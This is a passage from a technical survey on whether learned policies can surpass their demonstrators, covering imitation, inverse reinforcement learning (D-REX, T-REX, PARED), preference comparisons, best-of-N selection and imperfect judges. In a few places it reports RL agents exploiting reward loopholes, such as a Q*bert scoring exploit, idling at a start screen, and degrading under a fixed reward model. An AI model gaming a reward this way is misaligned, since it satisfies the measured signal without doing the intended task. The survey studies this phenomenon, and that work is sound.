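| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN, three rounds | SPIF, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

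SPIN came within 0.2 points of supervised fine-tuning on all three models, although it did somewhat better on a separate test of school mathematics. SPIF has the same ideal target but did better on all three models, so the choice of method still matters when training falls short of the optimum. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to stability. SPIN's training updates started very large and then collapsed almost to zero. One likely reason is that SPIN's loss has almost no gradient once the model separates demonstrations from samples by a wide margin, so the training signal can vanish long before the policy matches the writers.

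The proofs assume that the model can represent the writers' distribution exactly, which a small model imitating a much larger one probably can't. The argument for a ceiling also applies to self-play in which a judge labels the pairs, but the target then depends on the judge's preferences and is no longer limited by the writers' ability.

### Copying the writers without their mistakes

A policy that matches the writers makes their mistakes as often as they do. If it always gave the writer's most common answer, *c*, its average reward would be 2 instead of 1.5. Developers can get part of this gain by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely answers even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the policy squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises the average reward to 1.76.

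The gain can be much larger for answers with many steps. Suppose a writer gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Only 35% of their calculations are free of errors, but a policy that always takes the writer's most common choice at each step gets all ten right. Brown and colleagues are more cautious, saying that a cloned policy usually performs about as well as the demonstrator's average, and at best slightly better if the mistakes are roughly uniformly random.

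Systematic mistakes don't cancel out. If the writer gave *b* 60% of the time and *c* 30%, the average reward would be 1.2, but the most common answer would have a reward of only 1. The most common kind of answer may also differ from the most common text. If the original writer had 100 equally likely ways of wording *c* but always gave *a* as the same stock phrase, each version of *c* would have a probability of 0.6%, and the stock phrase would be the most probable text at 10%.

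Removing mistakes can therefore bring a policy up to the best answers the writers give, but it can't produce *d*.

### How accurate an inferred reward must be

A policy can go further if it learns what the demonstrator was trying to do. A learner that watches a robot stumble forwards might infer that moving forwards is good, and then find a way to run. Brown and colleagues prove a condition that guarantees an improvement of this kind. The learned reward is again a weighted sum of features, $\hat R = \theta^\top \phi$, here with the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most 1, and the true reward is $R^* = \hat R + \epsilon$. Their Theorem 1 guarantees that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ has a higher average true reward than the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ if

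$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \|\Phi_{\pi^*} - \Phi_{\hat\pi}\|_\infty + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The terms are as follows:

- $J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D})$ is the demonstrator's shortfall, the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the demonstrations.
- $\|\Phi_{\pi^*} - \Phi_{\hat\pi}\|_\infty$ is the largest difference between the best policy and the learned one on any single feature, totalled over the task.
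- $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward in any situation, whether or not the demonstrator ever encountered it.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ adds up the errors over all the steps.

The factor of 2 appears because the learned reward could be too low for the best policy and too high for the learned policy.

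If an answer counts as a single action, $\gamma = 0$. Suppose training finds the answer with the highest learned reward. The feature term then doesn't make the condition harder to meet, because on the learned reward the learned policy scores at least as well as the best policy. In the four-answer example, the best answer has a reward of 3 and the writer averages 1.5, so the condition becomes $1.5 > 2\|\epsilon\|_\infty$, which means the error must stay below 0.75 on every answer. Then *d* scores above 2.25 and *b* below 1.75, so training picks *c* or *d*, and either beats the writer's average.

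The condition covers every answer, including those nobody has written or sampled. The earlier answer *e*, with a true reward of −2 and a guessed reward of 5, is enough to break it. Better demonstrators make the condition harder to meet. If the writer averaged a true reward of 2.9, the error would have to stay below 0.05. In a long task with $\gamma = 0.99$, the demonstrator's shortfall must be more than 200 times the largest error.

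The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a policy to surpass the demonstrator. The reward fitted to the 100 demonstrations assigns *d* a value of minus infinity, so this reward has infinite error. A policy that maximises it still produces *c*, which is better than the writer's average.

### Adding noise to make worse examples

An earlier method, T-REX, learned a reward from demonstrations that a person had ranked. Brown and colleagues remove the person with a method called Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which works in four steps:

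1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. Run the copy at several noise levels. At a noise level of 0.25, for example, it takes a random action a quarter of the time.
3. Label every run with less noise as better than every run with more.
4. Train a reward on these comparisons, then train a new policy on the reward.

The method assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes performance worse. The demonstrations don't contain this information. If moving forwards becomes rarer as the noise increases, the learned reward will favour moving forwards, and the new policy can do more of it than the demonstrator did. A feature that is equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter.

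Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. The demonstrators were agents whose training the researchers had stopped early. For the games, they also ran a baseline that rewarded the agent only for staying alive.

| Task | Best demonstration | Copied policy | GAIL | Reward for staying alive | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,700 | – | 2,072 |
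| Half Cheetah | 188 | −116 | 85 | – | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 0.3 | 69 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 62 | 0 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 554 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 365 | 624 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. But rewarding survival also beat it in three of the seven games, so surpassing these demonstrators did not always require learning much about their goals. Enduro and Seaquest are stronger evidence for D-REX, because an agent can survive there indefinitely without scoring. On Q\*bert, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

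The scores for D-REX are the best of three training runs, and the results varied a lot on some tasks. For the Atari games, the researchers also added runs in which the agent did nothing, and they labelled these runs as the worst. Without them, the agent sometimes sat at the start screen to collect small rewards.

Imitation is optimal when the policy matches the demonstrator, but real training runs don't match exactly and can perform better or worse. GAIL scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration on Hopper, and the copied policy beat the best demonstration on Q\*bert.

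Adding noise probably wouldn't work as well for text. Replacing tokens at random produces garbled sentences, so the learned reward would be higher for fluent text, which doesn't help distinguish a valid proof from a fluent but flawed one. Choosing at random among whole answers would avoid garbling, but in the four-answer example a random choice averages 1.5, the same as the writer, so the assumption that noise makes answers worse fails. Answer *d* would also appear only in the noisy samples, which the method labels as worse.

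### Language-model rewards from demonstrations alone

Several recent methods derive a reward from demonstrations and then train a language model on it by reinforcement learning. Papers on these methods usually report that the trained model beats supervised fine-tuning. Beating the demonstrators is a separate and usually stronger claim. If the demonstrators' average score is 1.5 and the fine-tuned model's is 1.2, a method that reaches 1.4 improves on fine-tuning but is still worse than the demonstrators.

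#### Rewarding the change that fine-tuning made

Zhang and colleagues use the difference between the model before and after fine-tuning as the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{pre}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the pretrained model and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned one. Answers that fine-tuning made more likely get positive rewards, and further training makes them more likely still. This also works on prompts without demonstrations.

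They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a public collection of 326,000 demonstrations, then trained it on this reward with prompts from UltraFeedback. Its average over four types of test rose from 29.96 after fine-tuning to 32.43, while SPIN scored 28.29. Most of the gain was in instruction following and conversation, and school mathematics scores barely changed. On the conversation test, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.2%, but the length-corrected rate rose only from 9.0% to 12.5%, so longer answers probably explain part of the improvement. With LLaMA3-8B, instruction following improved greatly, but the score on graduate-level science questions with step-by-step reasoning fell from 25.7 to 18.3.

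All of these comparisons are with the fine-tuned model. The exact solution shows when the method could also surpass the demonstrators. Suppose fine-tuning has reproduced the writer perfectly, and reinforcement learning uses a drift penalty of weight 1 measured from the fine-tuned policy. The result is proportional to

$$\frac{w(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{pre}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the four-answer example, this policy gives *c* 99.9% of the time, for an average reward of almost 2. One round of SPIN with $\beta = 0.5$ has the same solution. The policy goes further than the writer because it exaggerates how the writer differs from the original model.

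That difference isn't always an improvement. Suppose the original policy had given *c* 70% of the time and *a* only 0.1%, with the writer unchanged. Fine-tuning would then raise the probability of *a* 100-fold, and the policy trained on the reward would give *a* in 92% of cases. Its average reward would be 0.12, far below the writer's 1.5. The reward favours whatever the demonstrations made more common, including a mistake that the original model almost never made.

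#### A reward for every token

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) use a similar reward but calculate it for each token and compare the fine-tuned model with a checkpoint from halfway through its training. They prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method for recovering a reward from an expert's actions. Under this interpretation, a token's log-probability equals its reward plus the change in expected future reward. When summed over a response, these changes cancel out except for the expected future reward at the start.

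In one example, the researchers took a correct calculation of overtime pay and changed a multiplier of 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens hardly changed. A reward for the whole answer would not show where the mistake was.

*Beyond Imitation* tests the method on four pretrained models from different families, each with four to eight billion parameters, using 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca that were largely written by other language models. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use the same prompts, so new prompts cannot explain any gain. The paper reports consistent improvements over the fine-tuned models. Three of the four evaluations measure the win rate against the fine-tuned model itself, so a win there is not evidence that the resulting model surpasses the models that wrote the demonstrations.

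The paper also gives a bound on how much of a gain in the learned reward carries over to the true one:

$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{learned gain} - 2H\,\|r - \hat r\|_\infty$$

where $H$ is the length of the answer in tokens. For a 200-token answer, an error of just 0.01 per token means that the learned reward must rise by more than 4 before the bound guarantees any improvement. The "true" reward in this analysis is also one that explains the demonstrations as nearly optimal choices. If the writers can't produce *d*, that reward already gives *d* a low value, so the bound provides no assurance about answers beyond their ability.

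#### A scorer with eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes PARED, a method that trains a scorer to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's samples, as in adversarial imitation. The scorer's only inputs are eight features of each answer: ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, the mix of topics, and length. Another language model, with 27 billion parameters, supplies the ratings, so the quality signal doesn't come from the demonstrations alone.

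The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which wrote answers suitable for either adults or children. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and had another model judge its answers against those of the original Qwen model. The table shows win rates with ties excluded:

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
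| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO with demonstrations always preferred | 82.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then the two ratings alone as the reward | 73.8% | – |

PARED outperformed fine-tuning at both sizes, and with 500 demonstrations it did so even without a fine-tuning stage. Training on the two ratings alone made the fine-tuned model worse. The demonstrations therefore added information the ratings lacked, possibly how much each feature should count.

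The scorer was less useful for choosing among answers from a single model. When it picked the best of 16 answers from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, its choice beat a random one 58.2% of the time. It was much better at telling that model's answers apart from the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much, but the scorer may also have learned more about where an answer came from than about how good it was.

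PARED usually retrains its scorer as the policy changes, which limits how far the policy can surpass the demonstrators. If the demonstrations are more helpful than the policy's answers, the scorer rewards helpfulness. A frozen scorer could keep rewarding it after the policy became more helpful than GPT-5.1, but a retrained scorer would start to treat the extra helpfulness as a sign that the answer came from the policy.

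The win rates in the table don't show whether the policy ever reached the demonstrator's level. A policy could have an 85.8% win rate against a small model and still lose to GPT-5.1 on almost every prompt. A direct test would have judges compare the trained policy's answers with new GPT-5.1 answers to the same prompts, without knowing which was which.

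## How comparisons let a model do better than its annotators can write

Imitation pulls a policy towards the people who wrote the demonstrations. Comparisons don't, because a judge can prefer an answer that no annotator could have written. The usual explanation of how this leads to a better policy has four steps:

1. The policy occasionally gives an answer better than any its annotators would write.
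2. An annotator who sees that answer next to an ordinary one prefers it.
3. The reward model learns from many such choices what the preferred answers have in common.
4. Reinforcement learning makes answers of that kind more common.

In the four-answer example, the writer can give nothing better than *c*, which has a reward of 2, but the policy occasionally gives *d*, and the reward model trained on the 200 comparisons correctly scores *d* above *a* and *b*. If it gives the unseen *c* the same score as *b*, training with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ raises the share of *d* from 2% to 42% and the average true reward from 0.34 to 1.69, above the writer's average of 1.5. Lowering the penalty to $\beta = 0.25$ raises the share of *d* to 93% and the average reward to 2.85, well above the reward of *c*.

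The second step relies on people recognising quality that they couldn't produce, just as someone who can't play the violin can often tell which of two violinists is better. Comparisons also help because annotators vary in how well they write, and fine-tuning on their answers teaches the policy to imitate the worst as well as the best. They probably vary less when choosing between two answers. A reward model trained on their choices can give the poor answers low scores, which helps even if the policy never writes better than the best annotator.

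### What a perfect judge gains by choosing

Best-of-N shows how much judging can achieve by itself, because it only selects among answers that the policy already gives. Suppose the quality of those answers follows a normal distribution. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives the expected advantage of the best of $N$ answers over the average one, in standard deviations:

$$e_N = \int z\, N\, \phi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{N-1}\, dz$$

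Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $z$. The factor $N\phi(z)\Phi(z)^{N-1}$ is the density for one of the $N$ answers having quality $z$ while all the others are worse.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) measures the fraction of the policy's answers that the best of $N$ outranks. If there are no ties, this fraction averages $N/(N+1)$, whatever the shape of the distribution. The table shows both measures for a perfect judge, along with the results for the original policy in the four-answer example.

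| Answers drawn | Average percentile of the best | Gain if quality is normal | Chance that the best is *d* | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 0 | 2% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 67th | 0.56 | 4% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 80th | 1.03 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 16 | 94th | 1.77 | 28% | 1.56 |
| 100 | 99th | 2.51 | 87% | 2.75 |

In the example, 15 draws are enough to beat the writer's average, and 34 are enough to beat *c*. The gain is smaller when the judge is imperfect. In the Gaussian model of *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality produces half the gain that a perfect judge would.

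The gain grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of $N$. According to *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, going from 8 draws to 1,024 multiplies it by only 2.3. If the annotators' typical answer is two standard deviations better than the policy's, a perfect judge needs 28 draws to match it. If it is four standard deviations better, the judge needs about 19,000. The gain is larger in the four-answer example, about 4.1 standard deviations with 100 draws, because *d* is much better than the policy's usual answers and still fairly common.

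Training can improve answers more than a single round of selection can, because it changes what the policy samples. Suppose developers keep the best of 16 answers, train the policy until it reproduces those winners exactly, and then repeat both steps. The policy now gives *d* 99% of the time, as if a judge had chosen from 256 of the original answers, though developers never had to draw more than 16 answers to get one winner.

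A judge can choose a better answer only once it has appeared, however many rounds there are. A partial exception is a reward model that has learned *why* some answers are better. It might give a high score to an answer better than any a judge has seen, and reinforcement learning could then move the language model towards that answer in small steps.

### Ranking flawed demonstrations

T-REX, the predecessor of D-REX, tests that possibility. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) start with poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. They use the Bradley–Terry model to train a neural network to score each moment of play so that higher-ranked demonstrations have higher totals. The network trains on comparisons of short clips instead of whole episodes, which provides thousands of training pairs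 from a dozen demonstrations. A new agent then trains on the learned reward, without anyone judging its behavior.

For each of eight Atari games, the researchers took 12 demonstrations from an agent at different stages of its training and ranked them by game score. They hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network. They then checked whether the learned reward kept rising with the true score when play was much better than the demonstrations.

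| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Learned reward follows true score on better play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | Yes |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | Yes |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | Yes |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Weakly |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | Weakly |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | Weakly |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | Yes |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | Yes |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, although these scores come from the best of three training runs. The five games marked "Yes" are the best evidence for extrapolation. The very high score on Q\*bert is much weaker evidence, because the agent found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. On simulated robots, T-REX beat the demonstrations in every test with two robots but did worse in one of the two tests with a third.

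Two further experiments used people. In one, novices played five games and the researchers ranked their episodes by true score. T-REX beat the best human episode on three games but not on Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman. In the other, crowdworkers ranked the software demonstrations by watching videos. Their majority choices agreed with the true ranking for only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Neither experiment had the same people play and rank, so neither shows directly that someone can judge play that is better than their own.

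In the four-answer example, a ranking of *a*, *b* and *c* could show that *d* is better than *c* if *d* improves on *c* in the same way that *c* improves on *b*, perhaps by being clearer. If *d* is better for a new reason, the ranking contains no evidence that it is better.

### Model summaries against human ones

The best-known early result for language models comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on summaries of Reddit posts that the posters had written, then collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries and used them to train a reward model and a policy. Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was only fine-tuned, the figure was 43%. The policies also wrote longer summaries, which explains part of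 their advantage. After a correction for length, the preference rate for a 6.7-billion-parameter policy was still about 65%.

The policy therefore surpassed the people whose writing it had learned from. This is weaker evidence that people can recognise better summaries than they could write themselves, because the posters were not the judges. Stiennon and colleagues had trained the judges to assess how well a summary conveyed the post to someone who hadn't read it, but the posters had no such instructions. A careful annotator might well have written a better summary than the poster did.

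Reference summaries can be easy to beat. On a set of news articles, the same annotators preferred an article's first three sentences to its human-written summary. Stiennon and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for a baseline. Their comparisons took thousands of hours of annotators' time, and nobody knows how good a fine-tuned model would have been if the annotators had spent those hours writing summaries.

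The comparisons also included some of the posters' summaries alongside the models' samples. These were linking comparisons, as defined earlier, so the success does not show what comparisons between policy samples can do on their own.

The experiment better supports the third step, in which the reward model generalises. Annotators made small edits to improve summaries, and a separate group of people preferred the edited versions 84.1% of the time. The larger reward model preferred them 82.8% of the time, so it had evidently learned more than a rough sense of which summaries were bad. It was also biased towards longer summaries. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

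Other early models did less well against people. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), evaluators preferred GPT-3's summaries to human ones 19% of the time and InstructGPT's 35% of the time. Fine-tuning on summaries that a model had revised in response to only 100 pieces of written feedback raised the rate to 51%, with a margin of five points, which is about level with the human writers.

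The results of more recent comparisons depend heavily on who is judging. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) asked ten annotators in several languages to choose between a human text and two machine texts, with the option of rejecting all three. They chose the human text about half the time, while random choice would have picked it at most a third of the time. But annotators tended to prefer the human text when they could identify it and the machine texts when they couldn't. Even for emotional questions, three of four annotators preferred the machine's answers.

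If knowing the source changes readers' judgments, some of their preference for human writing is probably loyalty to human authors. But the texts that are easiest to identify as human may also have a quality that machine writing lacks, which could explain the result instead.

Large preference datasets now rarely include human answers, so they can show which model answers people like best but not whether those people could have written better ones. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, both answers in every pair came from a pool of 17 models, and three to five people judged each pair.

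### Two claims about judging and producing

The phrase *generation–verification gap* refers to the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In reward learning, people use it for two different claims:

- People judge answers better than they write them.
- A neural network needs less data to learn a good scorer than to learn a good policy.

The first claim is about annotators, and the argument for surpassing them depends on it. The second is about learning, and could be true even if annotators wrote perfectly. In a maze, for example, a network learning what counts as a good route only has to learn that routes reaching the exit are better than routes that don't, while a network learning a policy directly has to learn the right turn at every junction. This would be true however good the person supplying the data was at mazes.

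In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain why training a reward model first usually works better than training the policy directly on the same comparisons, as DPO does. They use the maze as an illustration. In theory the extra step shouldn't help, because a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and scoring new samples with it adds no human judgments. They prove that both methods produce the same policy if the optimisation is exact and the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards.

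In practice the routes led to different policies. The researchers trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. Both methods used the same comparisons, starting point and optimiser. In the two-step version, they drew 25 summaries for each post and used the reward model to pick the best and the worst as a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-step version won by a roughly constant 10 to 12 percentage points, whether it used all of the comparisons or only a fraction.

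Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap and ruled out more training data for the policy, because nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference. They favor the second claim as the explanation. If the reward is simpler than the best policy, the network learns a simple reward first, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are best for some simple reward. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of N summaries as one the same size as the policy.

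The explanation also predicts that the gap should disappear when scoring is no simpler than writing. The researchers tried this in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** Choosing two words involves hardly any planning, so the policy should be about as easy to learn as the reward. The advantage of the two-step version shrank to about one percentage point at most.
- **A reward that requires knowing the answer.** They replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human reference. A perfect scorer would have to know the reference for each post, and could then simply copy it out. The two-step version had no advantage.

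Even if the explanation is right, it would explain only why one method learns faster from limited comparisons. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to vanish with unlimited comparisons, which would completely determine the policy. Both methods learn from the same human choices, so the experiments provide no evidence that people judge better than they write.

### Learning to verify without learning to generate

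Part of this explanation is disputed. Lin and colleagues found that the reward implicit in a DPO-trained policy usually generalises worse than a separate reward model. This may be because the policy has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them, and producing them is harder.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that it doesn't have to. The implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed since the start of training, so a policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one while hardly ever producing a correct one. To separate them by a margin $\delta$, the total probability of correct answers need not grow by more than a factor of

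$$e^{\delta/\beta}$$

With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, this is about 7.4. A policy that originally produced a correct proof once in a billion attempts could become a perfect verifier and still produce a correct proof only about seven times in a billion.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that no fast method can find one in every network. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. On new pairs, its implicit reward ranked the correct route higher 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than a separate reward model did (98.0%). When asked to produce a route, the same model never gave a correct one, even for the networks it had trained on.

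Razin and colleagues instead argue that implicit rewards are weaker because they depend on exact wording. Raising the reward of one answer may not raise the reward of a paraphrase, and can even lower the paraphrase's reward. In their tests on UltraFeedback, implicit rewards were less accurate than separate reward models when the answers had been paraphrased or translated. But implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, subjects further from the training data.

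This account also fits one of the results that Swamy and colleagues cite as evidence for theirs. ROUGE-L scores a summary by its exact words, so a reward that depends on exact words should not be at a disadvantage. The two-word test may be similar, because two words leave little room for paraphrase. Neither experiment therefore distinguishes between the two explanations. A better test would use long answers that are as hard to check as to produce and whose quality doesn't depend on wording.

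The proof undermines one explanation of why implicit rewards are worse, but it doesn't refute the second claim. If anything, the Hamiltonian experiment supports that claim, since the same comparisons were enough to teach verification but far from enough to teach generation. However, a good scorer may not be sufficient, because reinforcement learning can't reward a correct route that the policy never samples.

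### Where the faster error rate comes from

People sometimes cite two error rates as further support for learning a scorer. *Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that handle unfamiliar objects, reports that the shortfall from imitating $n$ demonstrations shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a verifier's error in proportion to $1/n$. With 100 times as much data, the shortfall would fall to a tenth of its size and the verifier's error to a hundredth.

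They take these rates from Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, where the conditions are stricter. That paper compares two ways of training a policy to solve problems. One imitates $n$ correct solutions from an expert. The other samples $n$ solutions from the starting policy and has an annotator mark whether and where each becomes correct. The reward is higher for solutions that become correct in fewer tokens.

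The slower rate is a worst-case lower bound proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the expert's solutions vary in efficiency, so it is a serious obstacle only when they vary a lot. The $1/n$ rate that Li and colleagues quote is instead for the verifier's average error on samples from the starting policy. They describe the verifier as learning from the expert's data, but in the original theorem it is trained without expert solutions.

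For a fair comparison, one needs the theorem about the policy trained with the verifier. Its shortfall from the best expert is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{c_0} \cdot \frac{H \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $H$ is the maximum length of a solution, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The constant $c_0$ is the probability that the starting policy beats its own average by a certain margin, which grows with the expert's distance from the starting policy. In the four-answer example, 30% of the original policy's answers beat its average by at least one standard deviation, but only 2.1% beat it by two. Requiring the larger margin makes the guarantee about 14 times weaker. If no sampled answer reaches the margin, there is no guarantee at all. The faster rate therefore assumes that good answers already appear among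 the samples.

Setlur and colleagues also restrict the expert to policies within a fixed chi-squared distance of the starting policy. The writer in the four-answer example is at a distance of 359, almost entirely because they give *c* much more often than the policy does, so a limit below 359 would exclude them. Demonstrations are usually useful because they supply answers that the policy rarely samples, and the theorem therefore compares the two sources in a setting where demonstrations have lost much of this advantage.

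The advantage in Setlur and colleagues' theorem comes from marking varied samples, some of which are better than average. Those marks also carry more information than comparisons, because comparing two solutions never reveals whether either is correct. The rates don't show that a scorer is easier to learn than a policy, and Setlur and colleagues state that they don't assume this.

The experiments agree with the theorem under the same conditions. In one, a small model had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens that depended on the prompt. The "expert" demonstrations were correct answers sampled from the starting policy, so they contained nothing it couldn't already produce. Reinforcement learning with a trained verifier did better than fine-tuning on these demonstrations, and its lead grew with more data and longer answers.

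Choosing with a verifier also helped in Li and colleagues' robot simulations. A model that generated actions from the history of earlier attempts failed to open 20% of objects, compared with 2% when a verifier used the same kind of history to choose among proposed actions. They prove that choosing with any verifier that is right more than half the time beats taking a single proposal, if the verifier's mistakes are independent of the generator's. But the verifier's training included scores for wrong actions, so some of its advantage may come from training on labelled mistakes.

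## When raters can no longer tell which answer is better

A perfect judge who picks the best of 16 answers gets one that is 1.77 standard deviations better than the policy's average. Real raters make mistakes, perhaps most often on answers that none of them could have written, which are the answers comparisons are supposed to find.

### What an inaccurate judge gains

Let $G$ be an answer's true quality and $P$ the judge's score for it. Suppose both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. True quality then splits into a part that the score predicts and a part unrelated to it:

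$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, Z$$

The judge keeps the answer with the highest $P$. Because $Z$ is independent of the scores, it averages zero for the chosen answer, so the expected gain is $\rho\, e_N$, where $e_N$ is the perfect judge's gain.

With $\rho = 0.5$ and $N = 16$, the gain is about 0.88. A perfect judge would gain almost as much by choosing from three answers. The inaccurate judge would have to choose from about 2,900 answers to gain the 1.77 that a perfect judge gains from 16.

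Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove this result and check it in a simulation with 20,000 trials per setting. At N = 4,096, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 achieved 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain.

Developers usually measure how often a judge ranks a pair correctly, rather than a correlation. In this model, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which gives the following gains:

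| Accuracy on random pairs | Correlation $\rho$ | Gain from the best of 16 | Answers a perfect judge needs for about the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 2 |
| 67% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 3 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 | 8 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 | 13 |

Sampling more answers does little to make up for an inaccurate judge. A judge with 60% accuracy would need about 300,000 answers to get the same gain that a judge with 80% accuracy gets from 16.

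By the same formula, if the annotators' own answers are on average $m$ standard deviations better than the policy's, choosing among the policy's answers gives a better answer than writing one only if $\rho\, e_N > m$. With $m = 1$ and $N = 16$, the correlation $\rho$ must exceed 0.57, which corresponds to ranking about 69% of random pairs correctly.

### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that don't

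In practice a reward model usually chooses between answers, and it can be more accurate than the individual raters it learned from. Suppose raters guess half the time and otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers differ in reward by 1, raters pick the better one 62% of the time, compared with 73% if they never guessed. Developers then need about five times as many comparisons to measure the gap equally well. Unless they account for the guessing, they will estimate the gap as 0.47, but they will still rank the two answers correctly.

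Collecting more judgments doesn't correct a mistake that raters share. Suppose ten raters each give scores that have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. If their errors are independent, the average of their scores has a correlation of 0.88. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, the average reaches only 0.61, and adding more raters cannot raise it above 0.63.

### Why training can do worse than the formula

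The formula assumes that the answers are independent samples from a fixed policy and that the judge's errors have no pattern the selection could exploit. If $\rho$ is positive, the predicted gain never falls as $N$ grows.

Reddy M and Karmakar also tested judges whose errors followed a pattern. The task was to find a short program that turned given inputs into given outputs. Each program's true score came from running it, while a simple learned judge scored programs using only features such as which tokens they contained. With a small set of possible programs, the true score of the judge's choice peaked around N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, where a perfect judge reached 0.83. With a much larger set, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 reached 32% of the perfect judge's score at N = 4,096, and the true scores of its choices levelled off rather than falling. A judge with a correlation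 of about 0.77 was still improving at that point.

Reinforcement learning also changes the policy's answers, so a correlation measured on the starting policy may no longer hold. In another of their experiments, Reddy M and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs, using several rewards:

| Reward during training | Final score on real tests |
|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 0.06 |
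| Reward model refitted to another language model's judgments | 0.29 |
| Reward model refitted to real test results | 0.40 |
| Real test results for every program | 0.46 |

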